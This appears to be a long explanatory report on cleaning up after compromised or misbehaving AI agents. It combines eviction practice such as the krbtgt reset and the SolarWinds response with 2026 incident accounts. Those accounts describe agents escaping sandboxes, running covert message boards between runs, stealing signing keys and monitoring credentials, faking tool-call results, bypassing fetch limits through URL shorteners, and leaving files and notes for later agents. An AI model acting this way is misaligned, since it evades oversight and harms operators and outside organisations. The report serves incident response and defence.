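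An early but incomplete notice is better than a complete one that arrives months later, because the recipient can start replacing credentials sooner. But the operator should say which records they haven't checked, so that the recipient doesn't limit its search to the damage listed in the notice.

The number of copies a malicious package leaves behind depends on how popular it is and how quickly someone removes it. PyPI (2026) reports that a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package, was available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. People and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of those installs fetched the latest version, which comes to more than 100,000 copies. Mythos 5's package did far less damage, partly because it was new and hardly anyone had a reason to install it.

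### When a new agent finds the old one's leftovers

External state can also get back into the operator's later sessions. In tests described in *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same task, including instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them.

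Neither a new sandbox nor an empty context window would have prevented this, because the messages were on GitHub.

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert, but dealing with the effects outside those machines took longer. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the model had interacted with. There was less to repair because the maintainer of an open-source project had rejected an agent's malicious code. OpenAI's agents also used accounts at outside services.

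When someone publicly questioned that code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a public page may not show what people originally read. The operator should ask the service to preserve the edit history before asking it to delete anything, because the people affected may need to know what they saw.

### Offsetting what nobody can erase

Compensation offsets an effect without erasing it. If the shop's agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the second charge. But both transactions stay on record, the shop may lose a fee, and the customer may miss another payment before the refund arrives.

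Developers can prepare for this by pairing each risky action with one that offsets it, such as a booking with a cancellation. During a reset, a program can then work backwards through the record of completed actions. Each refund needs an ID that the payment company checks, so that a program that restarts after a crash doesn't pay the customer twice. The program also has to wait for running tool calls to finish, because of the late effects Khan found. Refunds need a login with permission to make them, so the operator should keep one.

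Some losses can be reversed only for a short time. The six-agency guidance published by Australia's ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The gym could have restored the customer's place on the list before the class. Afterwards, it could only have offered something else, such as a place in a later class.

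A correction also has to arrive before people act on the mistake. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July 2026, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had flagged it as spam and never passed it on, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a detective had followed up the tip in July, a correction in September would have come too late to save the time spent on it.

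False information can also spread into other records. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an AI system's classifications can keep influencing decisions after an organisation withdraws the system, because staff treat them as ordinary data. His best-documented case is an algorithm, not an agent, that the Dutch tax authority used to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and compensation was slow. According to government reports in 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. Money also couldn't undo the removal of children from their homes, which happened in more than 1,600 cases.

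### Limiting access or notifying the people affected

An operator can prevent many of these effects by limiting what the agent can reach from its sandbox. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The sandbox can connect only to the model, the keys for that connection stay outside it, and testers check the settings before each evaluation. Anthropic also built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs and alerts a person.

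Preventing actions that can't be undone means giving up some work. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some of those environments were still paused at the end of August. An ordinary operator would lose useful features. For example, the shop's agent can't register a webhook if it can't reach the payment company.

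Allowing only certain websites is easier, but it protects less. The agent can still send a harmful request to an approved site, or use that site to reach another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models used URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. After finding this and other problems, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Even cutting off access works only if the sandbox contains the agent, and OpenAI's models had escaped theirs through a previously unknown flaw.

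Notifying others lets the agent keep its access, but it creates work later, partly for other people. The operator has to search old transcripts and find the right person to contact. The recipients have to check their systems and replace their credentials because of someone else's mistake. Publishing the details can also expose the recipients' weaknesses, which is partly why Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report. In the United States, notification may no longer be optional for AI companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that officials said on 9 October they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

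Prevention is most worthwhile for actions that nobody can fully reverse, such as sending messages, publishing software and moving money. ASD recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those involving outside services or other users. The shop could let its agent read sales records freely but require the manager's approval before it opens an account, emails a customer or pays a supplier. Each approval request should name the login the agent will use and the person to contact if the shop needs to reverse the action.

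## What do evictions of intruders teach about resets?

An operator resetting a compromised AI agent has much the same aim as a security team evicting an intruder from a network. Intruders often prepare other ways back in, so closing the account they first stole may achieve little. Eviction means removing every way the intruder could return. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) published guidance on eviction to reduce the chance that an intruder "retains a foothold" in a network after the clean-up.

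### The login key that has to change twice

Many organisations manage the accounts on their own networks with Microsoft's Active Directory. When someone logs in, a server called a domain controller gives their computer a ticket, which the computer uses to reach other services without asking for the password again. The domain controller signs and encrypts tickets with a key that comes from the password of a special account, krbtgt.

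An intruder who copies the krbtgt key can forge a ticket for any user, including an administrator. Changing that user's password doesn't stop the forgery, because the ticket depends on the krbtgt key.

Changing the krbtgt password once doesn't stop it either. According to ADSecurity's *Active Directory Security Tip #8*, the account stores its current and previous passwords, and Active Directory checks tickets against both. Lancaster City Council's *Changing the "krbtgt" Account Password* explains that this makes the change smoother, because computers with old tickets can keep working until they get new ones. It also keeps forged tickets working. Suppose an intruder has copied key A:

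| Stage | Keys that Active Directory accepts | Does a ticket forged with key A work? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | A and the key before it | Yes |
| After the first change | B and A | Yes |
| After the second change | C and B | No |

The second change can come too soon or too late. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice CM0050* (2025) recommends waiting at least 10 hours, so that the first change can reach every domain controller. If the organisation has changed how long tickets last, the wait should be longer than that lifetime. But Tranquil IT, in its instructions for the open-source program Samba, warns that waiting too long gives an intruder time to copy the new key. A copy of key B made between the two changes will still work after the second. The organisation therefore has to cut off the intruder's access to the domain controllers before the first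 change.

The double change also disrupts legitimate work, because it invalidates the tickets of every application that depends on Active Directory. Some programs on other operating systems may be unable to get new tickets until the old ones expire.

Cloud keys can cause a similar problem. AWS lets a user have two permanent keys at once, so that programs can move to a new key without interruption. If the shop's operator creates a replacement for the 11:50 key but forgets to delete the original, anyone who has the original can still use it. And if an agent could read a key that signs tokens, revoking those tokens isn't enough, because a leftover program could sign new ones. The operator also has to replace the signing key and make every service stop accepting the old one.

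### The order of work after SolarWinds

In December 2020, CISA began responding to an intrusion through SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring program. Intruders had added malicious code to several versions of Orion and used it to enter the networks of US government agencies and private companies. They then got past multi-factor login and moved into Microsoft's cloud services by compromising the systems that confirm users' identities. The US government attributed the activity to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

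CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (May 2021) begins with finding out how far the intruder got. An organisation has to identify which systems trust each other and trace each credential the intruder could have taken. CISA treats every credential seen on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system later accessed from those accounts as compromised. If an agency can't confirm that all its credential activity was harmless, it should assume the intruder had the most powerful credentials on its Orion server.

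The eviction itself then follows a set order, shortened here:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Change the krbtgt password twice, and remove known malware while waiting for the changes to spread.
3. Check the software on network devices, reload trusted copies if possible, and restart the devices.
4. Remove suspicious multi-factor login tokens.
5. Rebuild the computers that the intruder altered.
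6. Regain control of administrator accounts, then change passwords and other secrets throughout the network.
7. Separate the cloud accounts from the on-site network, secure the powerful cloud accounts, and then revoke all existing Microsoft 365 tokens.
8. Restart all servers and workstations, and check that every step is complete on every system.

Disconnecting the network first makes it harder for the intruder to copy the new krbtgt key during the wait. The order within step 7 matters for a similar reason, because if the intruder still controlled an administrator account when the organisation revoked the tokens, they could use that account to get new ones. For the same reason, the shop's operator has to remove a leftover's permission to take on a role before refusing its old sessions.

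Partial removal can fail because an intruder can use the remaining access to regain the rest. Suppose an intruder finds an administrator's password on one computer and uses it to enter a second. If the security team rebuilds only the first computer, the intruder can return to it from the second. The team may not notice, because someone using stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user, as CISA warns. After an incomplete eviction, the organisation may stop looking while the intruder still has access.

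CISA's guidance is expert advice, not backed by figures comparing complete and partial evictions. CISA expected that following it would take the affected networks offline for three to five days. It allowed organisations to disconnect only the compromised computers, accounts and systems if they could reliably identify all of them. An operator with good records of what an agent did is much more likely to qualify for that kind of exception.

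### Why a password change didn't cover Midnight Blizzard

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as the same Russian intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the group broke into an old test account in late November 2023 by trying common passwords on a small number of accounts. The test account didn't have multi-factor login. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024.

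Microsoft's (2024) guidance for other security teams describes how the intruders extended their access. They found and took control of an old test application that had powerful access to Microsoft's main corporate environment. They also created several malicious applications, and a new user account to approve those applications' access. Finally, they used the old test application to grant a role that let them read staff mailboxes.

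Changing the first account's password would have locked the intruders out of only that account. The new user account had its own password, and applications like these sign in with their own credentials. Microsoft warns that attackers misuse such applications to keep access after losing the original account. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone tried changing only the password, so the case shows how access could have survived that step but isn't evidence of a failed eviction.

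Deleting everything created since November wouldn't have been enough either, because the old test application existed before the intrusion. Similarly, searching only for what an agent created would miss an existing application that the agent had added a new password to.

Microsoft found the activity in its logs of access to email. Searching for known bad network addresses wouldn't have helped much, because the intruders sent their traffic through home internet connections and frequently changed addresses. Microsoft advises organisations to review the permissions of every user and application, and to look most closely at unknown identities and ones no longer in use. This review can also catch an identity that an agent left behind, even if the log of its creation has expired.

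### Rules for resetting a compromised agent

These cases support several rules for a reset after a prompt injection or other compromise.

| Rule | Reason from the intrusions | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how far the compromise goes before acting, if waiting is safe | One stolen credential can lead to many systems | Trace what the agent's role, the permanent key and the rented machine changed |
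| Preserve evidence | Microsoft identified the attack from logs | Copy the transcript, logs and disks before deleting anything |
| Cut off access together | Any access left open can restore the rest | Disable the 02:00 job, delete the key and block both roles in one operation |
| Replace signing keys as well as tokens | An intruder with a signing key can forge more tickets | Replace the webhook's signing secret, and check that the server rejects the old one |
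| Rebuild what can't be trusted | A search may miss a hidden change | Put a reviewed report script on a fresh machine |
| Watch for a return | The intruders were patient | Set alerts for new keys and for failed logins with old passwords |

The changes can't all take effect at once, because some have to come before others and each takes time to spread. The operator should prepare all the commands beforehand and run them without long gaps, so that a leftover program has little time to use one kind of access to replace another.

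If the operator keeps a copy of the sandbox's memory as evidence, it should store the copy where no agent can read it and never resume it as a normal session.

An operator watching for a return also has to deal with how the compromise happened. If the supplier's spreadsheet is still in the shop's shared folder, the agent could open it in the next session and follow the same hidden instruction, even after the operator has removed everything the compromised session left behind.

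### When to shut down first

The main risk of finding the scope before acting is that harm continues in the meantime. If the rented machine is sending out the customer list, the operator should cut off its network access immediately, even without knowing what else the agent left. Having to clean up a second time is better than losing more data while making a complete list of what the agent left.

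CISA responded to SolarWinds with both a quick shutdown and a later, phased eviction. Its December 2020 emergency directive told federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down Orion immediately, according to a press release listed by CISA. Detailed eviction guidance came five months later, and covered agencies had until 16 July 2021, or 90 days from discovering further intruder activity, to finish the required phases. The shutdown closed a known way in but didn't remove intruders who had already moved elsewhere.

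An operator can often make a similar split within minutes by first pausing the sandbox, so that the agent can't create more outside resources from inside it, and then tracing the ones that already exist. On platforms that save memory, the pause also preserves evidence. The operator still has to block the rented machine and the permanent key separately if they may be causing harm.

A hasty shutdown can cause damage of its own. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, describes problems seen by the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents. Stopping an agent can corrupt data used by later steps, and isolating a store of search data can take a live service offline. Saul says improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker, but the presentation gives no figures for how often this happens. In the shop's case, if the operator cuts off the report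 program while it is replacing the sales file, the manager may find an incomplete file in the morning.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that if an organisation can't tell how far an AI incident has spread, it may suspend far more of its systems than necessary.

Saul recommends that the organisation write down in advance how each part of a system could be isolated, switched off or restored, what each choice would interrupt, and who can approve it. The shop could let anyone on duty stop the nightly report, but allow only the owner to disconnect the payment system. With these decisions already made, staff have much less reason to hesitate while harm continues.

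### How an agent differs from an intruder

An operator resetting an agent usually has advantages that a security team evicting an intruder lacks. The operator can give each agent its own identity, limit what it can create, and record its tool calls from the start. CISA warned agencies that the SolarWinds intruders might have had access for months, whereas the shop's agent ran for one morning under a role the operator chose.

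These advantages exist only if the operator has prepared. Saul says AI systems often create service accounts, keys and tokens that don't appear in the lists security teams use during an incident. Saul recommends a tested revocation plan and an inventory that records who owns each identity, what it can do and which part of the business depends on it.

A sandbox is also easier to rebuild than an organisation's servers and workstations. Replacing a sandbox may take seconds, while rebuilding those machines can take days, so operators should be much more willing to discard a suspicious sandbox than a company would be to discard all its computers.

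The agent's main advantage is speed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may happen faster than people can react. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter says an AI system might have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates it. For an agent that can create keys, automatic limits and a prepared shutdown command are therefore more useful than a plan that requires a meeting before revoking access.

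Agents also do harm with permissions they are supposed to have. Porter predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal breaches of company policy, including misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks. The article gives no method for this forecast, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The problem isn't unique to agents, since an intruder with a stolen password also appears to have permission. But removing an agent's access can disrupt more, because the shop may need the agent's bucket and report, while nobody needs an intruder's malicious applications.

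Permissions also determine where an agent can act. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says workshop participants doubted that isolating one computer would contain an agent connected to many tools and services. The workshop report calls for more attention to containment based on what an agent is authorised to reach. In the shop's case, that includes the cloud account.

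### What official guidance adds

NIST's current general guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025). Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies the guide's phases to AI systems. Under the framework, an organisation should revoke leaked keys during the response and can switch to a safe earlier copy of the system. During recovery, it should rebuild from trusted versions and test the result before putting it back into use. These steps are familiar from evicting intruders, but an earlier copy is safe only if it dates from before the compromise.

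NIST plans to update the guide for AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a separate part of the new guidance for each. Many resets could involve both. For example, the shop's agent was attacked through a spreadsheet, and its response could then harm the shop's customers.

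On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They use the term "super intelligence" because of an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" in official communications. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices, and several go further than ordinary eviction:

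- Before starting, operators should identify and restrict the ways an agent could restart its code or reopen its access later. They should use disposable infrastructure where possible.
- If an incident happens, systems should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents, and the operator should check whether those agents were involved.
- Operators should save the model, its environment and its logs as far as the investigation needs them, including tool calls that the system refused.
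- They should revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels.
- Before restarting, they should confirm that the monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls work, and can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

Pausing similar agents is a sensible addition, because a fault in one agent may well appear in another that uses the same model, instructions and tools. The agencies also want people to verify important facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family, because a model from the same family could make the same mistake.

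Recovering from an incident during training poses a further problem that ordinary eviction doesn't. Training changes the model, so resuming it carelessly could reward the behaviour that caused the incident or teach the model to make that behaviour harder to detect. The agencies ask developers to design recovery so that it does neither. Operators who reset an agent without training its model don't have this problem.

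The practices mainly address companies that build or test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices particularly concern unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Their central term, "control incident", covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The shop's prompt injection would fall outside that definition, although it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction makes little difference to the clean-up, because both kinds of incident leave the same things behind.

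In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, criticises the practices because they list the model, harness, host computer and network as the layers to monitor, but not identities, application permissions or tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this kind of security work, but the Midnight Blizzard intrusion supports the criticism. The intruders kept their access through applications and accounts, which an operator watching only computers and network traffic could easily miss. An operator who follows the practices should therefore also monitor the logs of the login service and the cloud account.

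## What did OpenAI's clean-up after the Hugging Face incident show?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first left their sandboxes at OpenAI. OpenAI had to clean up its systems twice. After the first clean-up, on 5 July, agents regained internet access in less than three days. The second began on 19 July and was much more extensive, but OpenAI was still finding things to shut down ten days later.

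### Separate containers and a shared service

OpenAI gave each test run its own container, which should have kept the runs apart. But agents often need to install software, and OpenAI didn't want the containers to contact public download sites directly. Instead, the containers got software through Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software packages that OpenAI ran on its own systems. According to OpenAI, many runs used the same Artifactory credential.

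The credential let agents leave files in Artifactory as well as download packages. OpenAI dates the first such file to 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, and from the next day other agents began to find notes like this and add their own, without having to break into anything. The notes grew into a message board that any later run could read, whatever had happened to the container of the agent that wrote them.

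METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the effect of resetting one of these containers. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and wiped recent activity from its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board, so the agent could read about work it no longer remembered.

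Some agents also set up tripwires, which stayed behind and sent information to the board after the agents had submitted their tasks and stopped running.

Sharing the credential also made the clean-up harder, because OpenAI couldn't revoke it for one misbehaving run without cutting off every other run that used it.

### The clean-up of 5 July

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. They then installed plugins that let them run commands inside the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

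The clean-up came eight days later, after the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas, the plugins and changed settings. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route to administrator access and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July.

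Much of this was good practice. The responders kept the evidence and rebuilt the service instead of deleting only the accounts and plugins they had found. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, so the repair would have appeared to work in a quick test that day.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw, which OpenAI hadn't known about. Within sixteen hours, they had started a new message board by writing messages in directory names. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent could create these directories without logging in, so revoking the shared credential didn't stop them. On 9 July, four days after OpenAI revoked the old credentials, the rebuilt service issued new access tokens valid for a year.

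The rebuild erased the old message board, but only as a side effect. An internal team had seen agents using the board in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert also knew about it, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant it was. They were repairing a compromised service that had also been a channel between runs that were supposed to be separate. To close the channel, they would have had to find every part of Artifactory where one run could leave something for another to read.

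The agents may also have kept a tendency to communicate without authorisation, learned in training, that no search of Artifactory could find. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the activity was in training while the first message board and internet route existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common as training went on. It thinks training reinforced the behaviour and made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later.

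If that is right, the clean-up removed the notes but left a model that was more likely to write new ones. This explanation is reasonable but less certain than the dates, because the review doesn't show that a model without this training would have failed to find the directories.

### A key left for another model

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens and made themselves an administrator token.

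Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, together with code for making tokens. The new agents used both to regain administrator access.

The responders of 5 July didn't miss this material, because the only theft of the key in OpenAI's timeline came eight days after their clean-up. Nobody cleaned up between 13 and 19 July because OpenAI didn't yet know there was anything to remove. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine, and that activity on the message board had dropped significantly by the end of 13 July. Someone who looked only at the running agents could have concluded that the problem was over.

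OpenAI notes that the 19 July agents didn't need to keep a program running in the service, since they could create new administrator credentials at any time. They could have returned even after responders killed their processes and deleted their accounts, as an intruder with a stolen krbtgt key could.

This is strong evidence that something one agent leaves behind can help another, even when the two share neither a conversation nor a model, but it is only one case. OpenAI linked that day's security alert to ExploitGym, a hacking test, and agents taking such a test are probably much more likely to look for a leftover key than an agent building a sales report.

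### The response of 20 July

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account.

Early on 20 July, responders shut down six Kubernetes pods that the agents had created. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised and started to rebuild the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

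| | First clean-up | Second clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Artifactory stopped working | A security alert |
| ExploitGym | Resumed within two days | OpenAI blocked it from running |
| Artifactory | Rebuilt and put back into use | Cut off from the research containers, then removed from that environment |
| Other infrastructure | No rebuild reported | Full rebuild of the compromised cluster |
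| Sandboxes | Kept, with tighter limits on requests to Artifactory | OpenAI required micro virtual machines and at first blocked all outgoing connections |
| Models | Stayed in use | Shut down in stages |

The counts include only what responders found, and the agents may have made more. OpenAI's timeline lists the deletion of agent-created pods and storage volumes at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but doesn't identify who deleted them. If the agents did, the six pods were only those left when responders looked. OpenAI also writes of removing "known footholds", so there may have been others that responders missed. The rebuild is more reassuring than the counts because it can remove things that nobody found.

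A rebuild doesn't revoke copied credentials, though, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention whether it replaced all 956 secrets that the agents had read.

The responders disabled the message repositories but kept their contents. The copy of the main message board that Wijk and colleagues studied dates from 20 July and came from a store of about 20 million files and directories, of which roughly 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. If OpenAI had wiped the repositories, the outside review would have lost one of its two main sources.

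### Shutting down the models

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test, but shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and any models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training).

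OpenAI says this checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why it took longer to find. In a 28 July update to its first public notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) had said that the research model was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. That could have been true of the model itself while the related checkpoint was still available. But the sequence shows how a company can report a shutdown as finished and then find another copy, even of its own model.

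OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the checkpoints' encryption keys. It had to deal with the derived models separately, as with derived credentials.

After OpenAI locked the model away, Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So nobody could repeat the test under different conditions to see what had led the agents to rebuild the message board. Keeping a copy for supervised experiments would have helped, but it would also have kept a dangerous model in use while OpenAI was still repairing its systems. I don't think an ordinary operator faces quite this choice, because someone who rents a model can switch to another without locking anything away.

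### Files in someone else's account

The agents had also left files outside OpenAI. From 9 to 13 July, they stored credentials, data and code in an account at a service that OpenAI doesn't name. The account belonged to a user whose login details were already exposed on the internet.

OpenAI saved the publicly accessible files and arranged their removal. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the saved files and contacted Hugging Face. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had come across the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI now had good evidence that its agents were behind the attack.

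Deleting the files without reading them would have removed one of the clues that connected the two investigations. OpenAI might still have connected them through the Artifactory address, but Hugging Face would have learned later who was responsible.

The agents used four outside accounts during the incident. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners, but it describes removing files from only one account. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had also set up two relay applications on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these to the July attack, and it doesn't report that anyone took them down.

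### How much can outsiders confirm?

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not review OpenAI's response, its planned repairs or the later compromise of its own systems. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that the events before and after those dates appear only in OpenAI's report. So the outside review doesn't confirm the details of the 5 July clean-up, the reuse of the key or the counts from 20 July. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, which is some reassurance, although CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

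Two parts of the story have better support. The reviewers' own data shows agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages from 8 July, so the first clean-up didn't isolate the runs from each other. Hugging Face also recognised the credentials and the outside account from its own investigation.

The records came from systems that agents had controlled. Agents had administrator access to the machines that stored the message board before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but didn't see any attempt succeed. They think major changes to the records are unlikely but can't rule them out.

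The two reports also seem to disagree about the agents' transcripts, though they could both be right. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked the result of a tool call. All of these were small, obvious tests. A log can accurately record a faked result, but that result is still a problem for a clean-up, because someone using the transcript to find leftovers would look for the effects of a command that never ran.

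It is less clear that an earlier response would have prevented the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its shorter summary that they "should have". Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would have ended the runs then under way. But if OpenAI had restarted the test after fixing only the flaws it knew about, as it did on 7 July, the agents could still have found another flaw.

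In September, a panel of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response" failed at once. The first clean-up fits this finding. OpenAI's list of repairs from 5 and 6 July covers credentials and network requests but includes no change to monitoring, and the agents then worked for eleven days before the next alert that led to a response.

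### OpenAI's plans for stopping runs

By 26 August, OpenAI had made some changes to how it stops agents. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools in training or testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

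On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty would be enough to pause it, provided that the monitoring system rated the alert as serious. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity, so a pause should come within about an hour. On 19 July, OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until five and a half hours after the alert.

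OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Their performance on the same incident doesn't show how well they would catch a different one.

The shutdown tools themselves were unfinished:

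| Planned change | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|
| Find and stop test runs across the company by type of workload, agent or test | In development |
| End a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond | In development |
| Shut down severe cases with no human involvement | Long-term goal |

The UN panel's announcement came almost four weeks later and doesn't report whether OpenAI had finished any of them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) warns that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can reliably control more capable agents, which may understand safeguards and plan around them. The panel isn't predicting a severe loss of control, but its concern applies directly to a shutdown tool, which has to run where agents can't reach it. On 19 July, agents had obtained credentials for the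 monitoring tool that raised the alarm.

All three plans are for stopping runs, and none would find and delete what a stopped run had left in a shared service or an outside account. OpenAI is addressing part of this problem by isolating, restricting or replacing the services its sandboxes can still reach, which should leave agents fewer places to store things for later runs. If an agent still finds such a place, a faster shutdown would end its run but leave any key it had stored there, where the next agent could find it.

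## How can an operator check that a reset is complete?

Suppose the shop's operator stops the agent at noon. The harness shows the run as cancelled, the agent's process is gone from the process list, and the cloud company confirms that it revoked the 11:40 token. Even then, the 02:00 job, the permanent key and the rented machine may still be working. To call the reset complete, the operator has to check every place where the old session could still have an effect, including those that are hard to inspect.

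### Three true reports and an unfinished reset

In an example from Zhu and Wang, two sources of authority, A and B, share a remote worker. Work authorised by A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside company. The operator then cancels the task, revokes A's token and sees that the process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still read it and turn the reservation into a real booking.

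| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepted the cancellation | The service received the request or tried to carry it out | Helper agents, queued messages and prepared actions |
| The process ended | That one program has stopped | Keys, schedules, and work on other companies' systems |
| The issuer revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived credentials, cached permissions and work that a service has already accepted |

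Putting the three together doesn't help, because none of them covers the queue.

A harness can also pass a narrow test of its stop button and fail a broader one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 design decisions into testable rules and applies them to Crewroom, a harness that Joshi built. Crewroom passed the test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the full checklist item, "A stop that is true everywhere". Developers have little reason to invent faults in their own software, but one developer's assessment of one program doesn't show how common such failures are.

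### Retiring one source of authority

Zhu and Wang propose a way to check whether the authority behind an old session can still cause a new effect. In the shop's case, that authority is the permission the operator gave to the morning session, agent-0417, along with everything the agent obtained through it. The method has five main steps:

1. Retire the authority in a permanent central record. From then on, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any permission based on it. The record also fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages already sent.
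2. Find all the work that currently relies on the retired authority.
3. Put a fence, like Khan's, at each place where effects happen.
4. Account for every message in transit.
5. Move shared work to another valid authority, or end it.

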